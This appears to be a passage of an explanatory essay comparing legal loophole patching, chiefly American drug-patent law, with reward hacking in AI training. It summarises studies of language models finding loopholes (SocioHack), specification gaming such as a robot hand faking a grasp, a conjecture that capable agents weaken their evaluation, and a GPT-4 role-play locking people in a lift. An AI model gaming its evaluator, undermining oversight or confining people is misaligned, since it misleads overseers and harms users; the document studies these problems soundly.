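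If a legislature takes L months to close a loophole and firms take s months to find the next one, a loophole is open for a share L/(L + s) of the time. If L is 60 and s is 12, that share is 83 percent. Halving the legislature's delay to 30 months lowers it to 71 percent. If the delay stays at 60 months and better advisers or software let firms find the next loophole in one month, the share rises to 98 percent. Under the unlimited-capacity test, these loopholes are still faults in the wording, but the delay determines how much firms gain from them.

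### The nearest unblocked strategy

New exploits tend to resemble the ones they replace. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI safety, explains why. Suppose an agent can choose between a harmful exploit that earns it 100, a slight variation on that exploit that earns 98, and what the rule-maker wanted, which earns 60. If the rule-maker bans only the exploit, the agent switches to the variation, which earns almost as much because it works in almost the same way. The agent does what the rule-maker wanted only when every option that earns more than 60 is banned.

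According to the article, this is likely to happen when an agent chooses actions for their results, the possible actions are too varied to list, and nobody can state exactly which results are good. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who wants to keep a program out of the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them has the same effect. Chess has far too many positions for that, but a programmer can still define a win exactly. A programmer who tells an AI to make people happy, and then forbids it to give them heroin, can neither check every alternative nor define exactly which results are good. Some other drug will probably have much the same effect.

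The article finds the same pattern in human law. When a government outlaws a profitable strategy, people very often switch to a similar one that falls just outside the new wording. If a patch describes only what the last exploit looked like, people can still use the same mechanism by making it look different.

### Patches to American drug-patent law

American drug-patent law has gone through this cycle more than once. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a company can sell a generic copy of a drug without repeating the original clinical trials. If the drug is still under patent, the generic company can argue that the patents are invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe them. If the brand-name company then sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't approve the copy for 30 months unless the generic company wins in court sooner.

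Some brand-name companies found they could get more than one 30-month stay. Muris (2003), then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, told the Senate that companies had listed new patents with the FDA for eight drugs after a generic company had already applied. The extra delays ranged from 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the late patents in five cases, and the brand-name company had lost all five. In one dispute, Biovail had already lost a patent case over its drug Tiazac when, just before the stay ended, it acquired the rights to another company's newly issued patent. It listed that patent too, which opened the way to a second stay.

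The company was exploiting the Act's wording when a late patent properly covered the drug, because the Act allowed another stay. When the patent didn't belong on the list, the company was instead exploiting the enforcer, the FDA, which accepted the company's claim without checking it.

In 2003 Congress limited brand-name companies to one stay for each generic application, as the FTC had recommended. Muris expected this to solve most of the problem, because a single stay had historically lasted about as long as the FDA's review or the court case would have taken anyway. But nobody was checking the list, and the FTC knew of at least a few drugs whose first stay had rested only on a doubtful patent.

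Brand-name companies could also delay a generic by paying the generic company. Suppose a drug earns the brand-name company 100 a year without competition. Once a generic arrives, the brand-name company earns 40, the generic company earns 20, and patients save money. If the brand-name company instead pays the generic company 30 a year to drop its patent challenge and stay out of the market, it keeps 70 and both companies are better off. In an FTC study of drugs challenged in the 1990s, nine of the 20 final settlements with the first generic company included a payment from the brand-name company.

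The FTC challenged several of these companies, and in fiscal year 2004 no settlement contained such a payment. In 2005 some courts ruled that most of these deals were legal under competition law. By fiscal 2006, about a year later, half of all settlements included payments, according to FTC staff. The Supreme Court did not restrict the deals until 2013, eight years after those rulings, when it held in *FTC v. Actavis* that they could be illegal and that courts should judge each one by its effects.

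After that the payments largely disappeared. The FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission under the Medicare Prescription Drug* lists 33 settlements in fiscal 2012 that delayed a generic drug and compensated its maker beyond moderate legal fees, and there were none in fiscal 2021.

The companies could still share the profits of a delay in other ways. For example, the brand-name company could promise not to sell an "authorised generic", its own cheap version of the drug. After courts ruled that this promise could count as a payment, its use fell from 19 settlements in fiscal 2012 to one in 2016. FTC staff then saw more companies promising not to license anyone else to sell an authorised generic, which can have the same effect if the brand-name company has no generic business.

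Between fiscal 2018 and 2021, FTC staff found 23 settlements, covering eight drugs, that let the generic company into the market but limited how much it could sell. If the limit is tight, neither company has much reason to cut its price. The generic company's reward then comes from the high prices patients pay, and the brand-name company doesn't have to pay it anything.

FTC staff call terms like these "possible compensation" because their effect depends on the market for each drug. Seventeen settlements contained them in fiscal 2021. Even if all 17 concealed a payment, the share of settlements with payments would have fallen from 24 percent in 2012 to 9 percent. The 2013 decision therefore did much to stop pay-for-delay, though it left companies with ways to achieve the same thing.

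Congress has not enacted the fixes that reformers proposed next. One bill would make settlements with payments presumptively illegal, another would limit how many patents a company can sue over, and a third would stop companies from moving patients to a slightly altered version of a drug to avoid generic competition. C4IP (2026), a coalition that campaigns for strong patent rights, asked congressional leaders in a letter of 4 December to keep all three out of any year-end legislation.

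Opponents also dispute that the rules still need much fixing. IPPI (2026), a research centre at the University of Akron's law school, told the Senate that for decades the first generic has arrived about 13 to 14 years after a drug's launch, even as the number of patents per drug has risen. This is evidence against the idea that drug monopolies are getting longer, but it doesn't show how soon generics would have arrived without the extra patents.

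### Training a language model against a growing list of patches

In real law the cycle takes decades. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fast version of it, with a language model in the role of the firms. The paper's benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. Of these, 32 are built from real rules with known loopholes, including airline ticket contracts, the cap on basketball salaries and drug-patent law, with the patches that later closed those loopholes removed. Another 20 are invented institutions with loopholes planted in them. The last 20 move the same planted loopholes to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, where the model can't rely on what it remembers of real law.

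In each round, the model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, and writes six plans for getting a high score. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. The simulator, a second model (Gemini-3-flash), translates each plan into actions from a fixed list that the first model can't see, works out their consequences from written instructions, and adds up the points. In a social media system, for example, a plan earns a point for every thousand views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account.

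A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Any other properly written plan gets

R = η + q

where q runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the plan's score ranks among those in its round, and η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. After each round, Gemini writes a patch against every successful exploit and adds it to the list for the next one.

Liu and colleagues checked the model's plans against the real patches they had removed. After ten rounds, the plans had exploited the loopholes behind 61.25 percent of those patches, and 90.85 percent of the strategies the model found matched at least one patch. They compared this with three search methods that also used 60 plans per rule system but didn't train the model. In the first, the model wrote all the plans in a single pass without seeing any patches. In the second, it was prompted again each round with the growing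 list of patches. The third combined and altered the best plans, as in evolution.

| Method | Known patches matched, real rules (%) | Strategies matching a patch, real rules (%) | Patches matched, invented institutions (%) | Patches matched, fictional worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
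| Training | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Training did best on the real rules, but it beat the single pass by only 7.5 percentage points. The untrained model could already find more than half of the known loopholes, perhaps because it had read about them. On the invented institutions, training roughly tied with evolutionary search, and in the fictional worlds it did worse than the single pass. Liu and colleagues point out that each invented system has one planted loophole, so a method that finds it has little left to discover. They report that a model trained only on the real rules did over 15 points better on the invented ones than a model trained on those directly. That suggests it had learned something general about loopholes, although the figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

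In the drug-patent system, the patches appeared in much the same order as in history. The earliest one limited companies to a single stay, the next ones restricted settlement payments, and later ones resembled the bills still before Congress. Liu and colleagues call this a tendency, not a guarantee. The pattern also comes from only one system, and a model trained on text about the 2003 law and the *Actavis* decision might well produce those loopholes first.

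### What slowed the search

Harsher penalties did little to stop the model. Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. At the top setting, the model would lose 2,000 points for a suspended account instead of 100. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. Becker's inequality would predict this, since a plan that follows the wording of the rules mostly avoids the outcomes that carry penalties.

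Changes to the training method didn't help much either. The most effective change made the model's plans less varied and reduced the average share of known patches it matched from 70 to 57 percent across three rule systems. The other changes left that average between 63 and 73 percent.

To see whether patching would eventually close all the loopholes, Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the real rule systems. The model kept finding new ones. In the drug-patent system it found 64, and the list of patches grew to 58. Many patches targeted what had earned the points rather than the mechanism behind it, so later plans could follow the new wording and still use the old exploit.

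Liu and colleagues conclude that exploits and patches don't reach a stable state. But the highest scores mostly came early, in round 12 for drug patents, and later exploits scored lower. In four of the five systems, no plan in the final round passed. The patches may have been working by then, at least by making exploitation unprofitable. They may also have blocked honest plans, because a list of 58 restrictions can easily rule out more than it was meant to.

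Liu and colleagues also asked the model whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative, and it flagged only 37 percent of them on average. It did well when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, but badly when the plan relied on an unclear procedure or on how two institutions interact. The model often refused a blunt request to hack a system, but it almost never refused to write a plan that would score well, even when the plan amounted to the same thing.

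These results depend heavily on Gemini, which simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged whether each strategy matched a real one. Human annotators agreed with 93 of 100 of its matching decisions and accepted about 90 percent of its translations of plans into actions. That makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't show that the plans would work against a real airline or court. One airline plan matched nine of ten known patches, which could mean that the plan was ingenious or that Gemini counted brief mentions as matches.

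The reward also favors exploits more than "get a high score" might suggest. A plan earns the full bonus only if it beats every earlier score and obeys every patch written since, so an honest plan that scores the same each round soon stops earning it. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when its training keeps rewarding new workarounds. Ordinary training may do so less consistently.

### Firms that learn where the line is

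Some governments are considering publishing rules as computer code, which firms could use to test in advance whether they comply. Clearer rules should reduce honest mistakes, but they also make it cheaper to find out exactly how much one can get away with. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable competitors. Each chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. A firm counts as clustering at the legal line when

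0 ≤ θ − r ≤ 0.045

where r is the risk its conduct creates and θ is the legal limit, initially 0.58.

In the model, 36.7 percent of firms clustered at the rule's limit when the rule was vague, and 41.1 percent did when it was machine-readable. Harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's scale. The share of firms whose measured scores clustered at the limit rose much more, from 28.1 to 40.3 percent, partly because a machine-readable rule measures conduct more precisely. A regulator that looked only at the scores would therefore overestimate how much firms had changed their behaviour.

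Ordinary updating had almost no effect on clustering. The regulator moved the limit and changed the audit rate whenever it saw too much harm or too many firms near the limit. Harm fell slightly, to 0.194, but clustering fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Many firms moved to the new limit.

Another version of the regulator kept the same audit budget but varied its audits at random and added a check on outcomes, so that signs of harm could trigger a review even of a firm inside the limit. Clustering fell by 3.2 points and harm fell to 0.177. Most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome check. Harm went back up to 0.197 without that check, but only to 0.179 without the random variation. Raising the number of audits by a third, with neither change, left harm at 0.196.

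The comparison makes the outcome check look somewhat better than it is. The budget covers audits but not the reviews that follow, and the rate of interventions more than doubled, from 4.1 to 9.8 percent. A real agency would need staff for this extra work. The reduction in clustering also disappears if we count firms within 0.08 of the line instead of 0.045.

He assumed all the numbers in the model rather than taking them from real firms. They include what each strategy costs, how much harm it does and how readily firms copy one another, which he assumed they do more when rules are machine-readable. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce clustering, not that real firms would behave this way. Its firms can respond to a patch by switching among the seven strategies, but they can't invent new exploits like those that kept appearing in SocioHack.

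### When patching converges

Patching a rule works when the next-best exploit is worth less than obeying the rule. A cyclist who cuts through Hart's park to save a minute will probably take the road once the park bans bicycles, because finding a vehicle the ban doesn't cover would take longer than the detour. A company that stands to lose most of a drug's profits has much more reason to keep looking for loopholes.

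It also helps if the patch removes something the exploit needs, as the 2003 limit on stays did. Only the law can grant a stay, and a company can't disguise its second stay as its first. But companies can pay each other in cash, in promises or through a share of the market, so rule writers who want to ban payments have to anticipate many forms of payment.

A broader description of the payment could cover them all. The pending settlement bill would presume that a deal is illegal whenever the generic company receives "anything of value" and agrees to hold back its product. This would catch most of the substitutes that appeared after 2013, but it would also put harmless deals under suspicion. C4IP's *Myths vs. Facts* (2026) cites Aubagio, a multiple sclerosis drug. Settlements let generic versions onto the market in 2023, although some of its patents ran until 2034. This shows that settlements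 can bring generics to market earlier, but not that they need payments to do so. Companies settled more cases after *Actavis* than before it, mostly without large payments.

A rule-maker can also list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends this for AI systems, because a new exploit is then forbidden until someone approves it. But new conduct that is harmless is forbidden too, just as the Linux checker rejects safe programs it can't prove safe. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers a less drastic option, a patch general enough to cover more than the behaviour that prompted it.

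AI could also shorten the delay before a patch. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators train models against a draft rule before it takes effect and have experts check any possible loopholes the models find. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) report in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that a language model found an apparently new way to reduce American taxes, and they see this as a promising tool for tax agencies. An agency that found such a strategy first could ask for a patch before anyone used it. But a taxpayer's adviser can ask the same model the same question and use the answer in the next tax return, while the agency waits for the legislature to change the law.

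## Whether training an AI model under an imperfect evaluator is the same problem

The argument that AI training has the same problem as law enforcement rests on three premises:

- The evaluator's score leaves out part of what the developers want.
- Training moves the model's behaviour towards whatever scores well.
- The model has limited effort, so putting more into one quality means putting less into another.

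If all of these are true, qualities that don't affect the score will suffer. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests would put little effort into making its code readable. Economists proved a similar result about human workers in 1991, and AI researchers have since adapted it.

### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

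In the model, a school pays a salary plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. It can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and the teacher decides how much effort to put into each. The best rate for the bonus is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the school of a little more work on basic skills and B₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs of effort. It measures how much work on thinking she gives up for each extra unit of work on basic skills.

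Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 5 and an hour on thinking is worth 8. If the extra hour takes half an hour away from thinking, the school gains 5 − 4 = 1 and should pay a small bonus. If it takes away a whole hour, the school loses 3 and shouldn't pay for test scores, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If work on basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, the extra hour increases the time spent on thinking, and the school should pay a larger bonus.

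Builders' contracts are another example. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure how much care the builder takes. If a job done without care is worth nothing, any bonus for speed draws all the builder's effort away from care, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, often do. They admit that homeowners' frequent design changes during the work could also explain this. The result also requires the builder to take some care without a bonus, so the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point.

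Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people don't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything. People who design rewards have much the same difficulties. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that nobody could define the right reward for every possible input and output of a language model.

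The advice about bonuses also applies to AI training. A designer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a weaker reward for speed may then give a better result. Not training on the reward at all would be the equivalent of a fixed salary, and would leave the model as its earlier training made it. The penalty β for drifting from a reference model is a compromise, much like a small bonus.

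### Which rewards can go wrong

A reward that leaves something out isn't necessarily harmful. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy reward could lower the true one. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is what a policy earns on average under the proxy and J₂ is what it earns under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse.

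Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never raise its score by switching to rooms worth less in total. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

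This assumes that the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. If it can also act at random, even the reward for two rooms is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with a 60 percent chance each day, scores 0.6 on average, while one that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0. But the true reward averages 0.6 a day for the first robot and 1 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is possible, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies.

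Almost any real reward is therefore hackable, but training won't necessarily produce a policy that hacks it. Under this definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict.

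*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the trained model with a starting point, called the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the base policy is ordinary human driving. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that training on a flawed proxy still improves the true reward by a minimum amount if it includes a large enough penalty for straying from the base policy. The more closely the proxy and the true reward are correlated, the smaller the penalty needs to be.

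Without such a limit, the loss can be severe. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is therefore 20, with 5 of each. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the system eventually drives the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, revenue and engagement end up at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1.

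In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rises at first and falls only later, so an early check could make the reward look sound. They also prove that the loss can be unlimited if an omitted quality can fall far enough and no amount of the rewarded qualities can make up for it. In their model, designers can avoid this by updating the reward as the system changes the world, but in practice they would have to notice what the reward had left out.

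### A theorem about unscored qualities

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) turn the argument into a theorem about AI models. They assume that an output has several qualities and that the evaluation covers only some of them. They also assume that the model's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the model has limited effort, such as computation, to divide among the qualities. In their setup, more effort always improves a quality, but each extra unit helps less than the last.

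Each quality has a true weight w, which is its importance to the developers, and each scored quality also has a score weight r. The model behaves as if it gave a quality the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w if the score covers it, and

(1 − λ)w if the score doesn't.

The evaluation weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the model's behaviour follows the score instead of the developers' purpose. Wang and Huang claim only that the model's behaviour fits the formula, not that the model calculates any of this.

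Under these assumptions, no unscored quality gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, most get less, and the total value of the output is below the ideal. This happens because the ratio of a quality's weight in the formula to its true weight is 1 − λ for unscored qualities and higher for scored ones. Since total effort is fixed, some effort that should go to unscored qualities goes to scored ones instead.

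Suppose the developers care equally about whether a program is correct and whether it is readable. Each quality equals the square root of the effort the model spends on it, and total effort is 1. The evaluator scores only correctness, with a score weight of 1. The ideal is to spend half the effort on each, for a value of √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414. The model instead maximises

√e₁ + (1 − λ)√e₂

where e₁ is the effort it spends on correctness and e₂ the effort it spends on readability. It therefore divides its effort in the ratio 1 to (1 − λ)².

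| Evaluation weight λ | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Value to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

The developers always lose some value when the evaluation weight λ is above zero, but the loss can be small. They lose 1 percent of the ideal value when λ is 0.25. When λ is 0.9, they lose 23 percent and readability almost disappears.

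The theorem also compares the model only with an ideal model that has the same total effort. Training may make a model more capable as well as distorting its priorities. If it doubles total effort to 2 while λ is 0.5, the value is 1.90, which is higher than the 1.414 that an undistorted model gets from an effort of 1. With a total effort of 3, the distorted model puts 0.6 into readability, more than the 0.5 that an ideal model would with a total effort of 1. The developers still get less value than the same total effort could have produced, but users may notice only that the product has improved.

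The premise about limited effort doesn't hold equally for all qualities. Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward for accuracy may improve coherence too. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the distortion, but argue that some of it remains as long as an unscored quality is not perfectly correlated with the scored ones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, a bonus for one task can increase work on another if doing either task makes the other easier. Developers therefore have to measure whether a particular unscored quality suffers.

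Wang and Huang propose predicting which qualities a model will overdo by dividing each quality's weight in the evaluator's formula by its true weight and ranking the results. If human raters struggle to distinguish an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, a reward model trained on their choices will probably give too much weight to pleasing the user, so we would expect flattery.

The ranking is more reliable than the ratio itself. A scored quality can get too much effort even when its ratio is below 1, although Wang and Huang state that it would get too little. In the example, if the score weight for correctness is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.95, but correctness gets 78 percent of the effort instead of half. The method also requires a list of the qualities that matter and their true weights, so developers can't use it to spot a problem with a quality they haven't thought of.

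### Whether a single score is to blame

The theorem assumes that some qualities have no effect on the score. Wang and Huang justify this by saying that any real evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, but the assumption doesn't follow from that, because a single overall rating can depend on every quality. For example, a reviewer who gives a program 7 out of 10 may have considered its speed, correctness and readability.

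They reply that a single score gives the model only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is. The model can then improve in only one direction, and everything else is outside the evaluator's control.

This reply fails if the score equals the developers' true objective. Suppose the score in the programming example is correctness plus readability, and the model's only objective is that score, so λ is 1. The model divides its effort equally and produces the full 1.414. The developers can't tell from the score how much of the total came from each quality, but they lose nothing by that, because their objective is the same total.

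Omissions and errors in the score cause harm. If the score gives readability half its true weight, a model with λ at 1 puts 80 percent of its effort into correctness and produces a value of 1.342, just as it did when the score ignored readability and λ was 0.5. If the score gives readability nine-tenths of its true weight, the value is almost ideal, at 1.412.

A score can also be wrong about individual outputs, and training searches for outputs with high scores. Suppose a model can choose among 10,000 answers, each worth between 0 and 10. If no score is wrong by more than 1, the answer with the highest score is worth at most 2 less than the best one. But if one worthless answer gets 50 extra points by mistake, it will have the highest score, and a thorough search will find it. Someone who checked a sample of 100 answers would probably miss it, and the evaluator would seem accurate.

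El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. The effect of strong optimisation depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If they are common enough, pushing the measure higher stops helping the goal or even harms it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal. Dropping it doesn't change the kind of effect when very large values of both are rare. They also give an example in which very large gaps are more common and too much optimisation does harm. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training, because one large mistake can matter more than thousands of small ones.

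Wang and colleagues also blame compression in their survey. They argue that an evaluator reduces a rich set of human aims to a simple score, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. This does harm only when one output is both worse and easier to produce, as the fabricated proof is. Wang and colleagues recognise this when they explain that training moves a model towards the evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to achieve there.

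### Whether tools outgrow evaluation

Many AI models now work as agents, which use tools such as web browsers, databases and programs that run code. Wang and Huang argue that adding tools makes reward hacking steadily worse, because each new tool has to work properly with the others. If every pair of tools creates one more quality to check, T tools create at least

T + T(T − 1)/2

qualities. Ten tools create 55 and a hundred create 5,050. A developer who can afford three checks per tool would cover 55 percent of the qualities with ten tools but only 6 percent with a hundred.

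Wang and Huang allow that some pairs of tools don't interact, but they assume that the share of pairs that do stays the same as the number of tools grows. Their reason is that there would be no point in combining tools that never interact. That doesn't rule out a falling share, since an agent's calendar may never interact with most of its other tools. If each tool interacts with only six others, the number of qualities grows linearly with the number of tools.

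| Tools | Qualities if every pair interacts | Covered by three checks per tool | Qualities if each tool interacts with six others | Covered by three checks per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 55% | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 210 | 29% | 80 | 75% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 6% | 400 | 75% |

One check can also cover many interactions. If an agent's job is to book a flight, we can test whether the browser, calendar and payment tool worked together by confirming that the airline has the right booking. That check would miss other problems, such as the agent storing a credit card number where others could read it. We can't work out how much a check misses by counting pairs of tools.

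Even if coverage does fall towards zero, the loss need not grow. Wang and Huang say that it does because distortion rises as coverage falls, but their main theorem, which they cite for this, doesn't prove it. In the square-root example, with λ at 0.5 and one scored quality among others of equal value, the developers lose 5.1 percent of the ideal value with two qualities in total, 5.7 percent with three, 3.5 percent with ten and 0.5 percent with a hundred. The scored quality still gets four times as much effort as any other, but with a hundred qualities that is less than 4 percent of all effort.

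The result changes if the score's weight grows with the number of qualities. If the weight equals the number of qualities, the loss rises from 11 percent with two qualities to 80 percent with a hundred. Wang and Huang's claim may therefore be true of real agents, but it needs a further assumption about how strongly the score influences behaviour. They suggest testing the claim directly by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores.

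### Agents that make evaluation harder

So far the evaluation has been fixed, but Wang and Huang also conjecture about agents that can weaken it. They assume that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, so an evaluator covers no more of it, and perhaps less. If an agent can also spend effort on making its output hard to assess, they conjecture that it will spend all its effort on the task until its capability passes some threshold. Beyond that, extra work on the task gains so little that the agent does better to spend some effort on weakening the evaluation.

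Their second conjecture is that a more capable agent could then produce worse results for its developers, at least for a while. They connect this with the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI system might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong. In their version, the agent's aims stay the same and only the payoffs change.

Firms have done similar things, such as buying the land around their chimneys to keep inspectors at a distance. But the proof is incomplete, because Wang and Huang haven't shown in general that the advantage of weakening the evaluation keeps growing as the agent becomes more capable. They also hold the evaluator fixed while the agent improves, whereas developers can also use more capable models as judges.

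### How training differs from law enforcement

Someone who exploits a law usually knows about the law and acts on purpose, but training needs no such intention. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the block over instead of lifting it. Training made flipping more common because it scored well, and the arm didn't have to know that anybody wanted a stack. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn that legal concepts such as intent don't necessarily suit AI systems. But exploiting an enforcer, as defined earlier, doesn't require intent.

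Threats work differently too. In Kleiman's example, Al and Bob both obey because the enforcer has announced whom it will punish, so it never has to punish anyone. In the basic form of training, a low score affects a model only after the model produces something that gets one. An exploit that never comes up in training never gets a low score, so the model may still use it later. This difference is smaller if a model can reason about how its developers will evaluate it.

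Giving a low score also takes almost no resources, so an automatic evaluator can give one to every bad output in a batch, whereas a court or tax office can run out of capacity to punish. Swamping, in which each violation makes the others less likely to be punished, therefore has no close counterpart when the evaluator scores everything. The evaluator can still fail to detect or correctly interpret a flaw in an output, and developers who rely on human audits can still run out of auditors.

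The two problems also differ in where motives come from. A factory owner wants to make money before any regulator arrives, and the regulator can only make some ways of doing so unprofitable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human agents come with their own aims, while an AI system's designer sets its aims. In principle, the designer and the system therefore start out in agreement, and conflict arises only because the reward differs from what the designer meant.

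A bad evaluator is more dangerous in AI training in one respect, because rewarding an exploit can strengthen the model's tendency to look for exploits, whereas a fine that is too low leaves a factory owner about as greedy as before. In Wang and Huang's formula, training would then raise λ, although their theorem treats it as fixed. But developers can also use training to try to change a model's motives directly, an option regulators lack.

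People also follow many unwritten rules at work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she could be charged for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it. A language model is somewhere between the two. Before this kind of training begins, it has probably learned from a great deal of human writing that people value their vases, but the training can still weaken its tendency to act on that if breaking them saves time and carries no penalty.

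### When the score is the only rule

The unlimited-capacity test holds the rule's wording fixed, but in training there may be no wording apart from the score. The Lego reward measured the height of the underside correctly, so the arm was exploiting the wording. But suppose a reward model gives a high score to a confident wrong answer. If that score is the only rule, the answer satisfies it. A better reward model would give the answer a lower score, but that would be a different rule, so the test can't distinguish exploiting the wording from exploiting the enforcer.

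Stating the task in words restores the distinction between exploiting the enforcer and exploiting the rule's wording. Suppose a developer asks for a program that can sort any list and tests it on five lists. A program that has only memorised the five answers breaks the instruction, and an evaluator that could test every list would reject it, so the program is exploiting the enforcer. If the developer's only requirement is to pass the five tests, the same program satisfies the rule and exploits its wording.

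Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example with a human evaluator. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The evaluator knew what grasping meant and would have rejected the trick from another angle, so the hand was exploiting the evaluator's limited view.

Developers of large language models now write much of what they want into specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Kolt and colleagues describe how companies train models against these documents. Some models can also consult the specification and reason about it before they answer.

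*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) compares this kind of training with a legal system. Its main example is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. Developers first write a list of principles, as a legislature writes laws. A model then criticises and revises answers using a principle picked at random, and later judges which of two answers follows a principle better. This corresponds to the work of a court. Finally, training changes the model to favour the better answers, which corresponds to enforcement.

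The written principles help distinguish exploiting the enforcer from exploiting the wording. A model exploits the enforcer when its answer breaks a principle and the judge misses it, and exploits the wording when its answer satisfies every principle but still does what the developers wanted to prevent. Some principles, such as "Choose the response that is most acceptable", are too vague for this distinction because, like "Drive Safely", they leave almost everything to the judge.

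Even a fairly specific rule needs interpretation. He and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to play a lift operator bound by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Passengers had told the operator that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone had to stay indoors. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When it was later told that time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm. The model made opposite decisions under the same law because its view of what counted as harm had changed.

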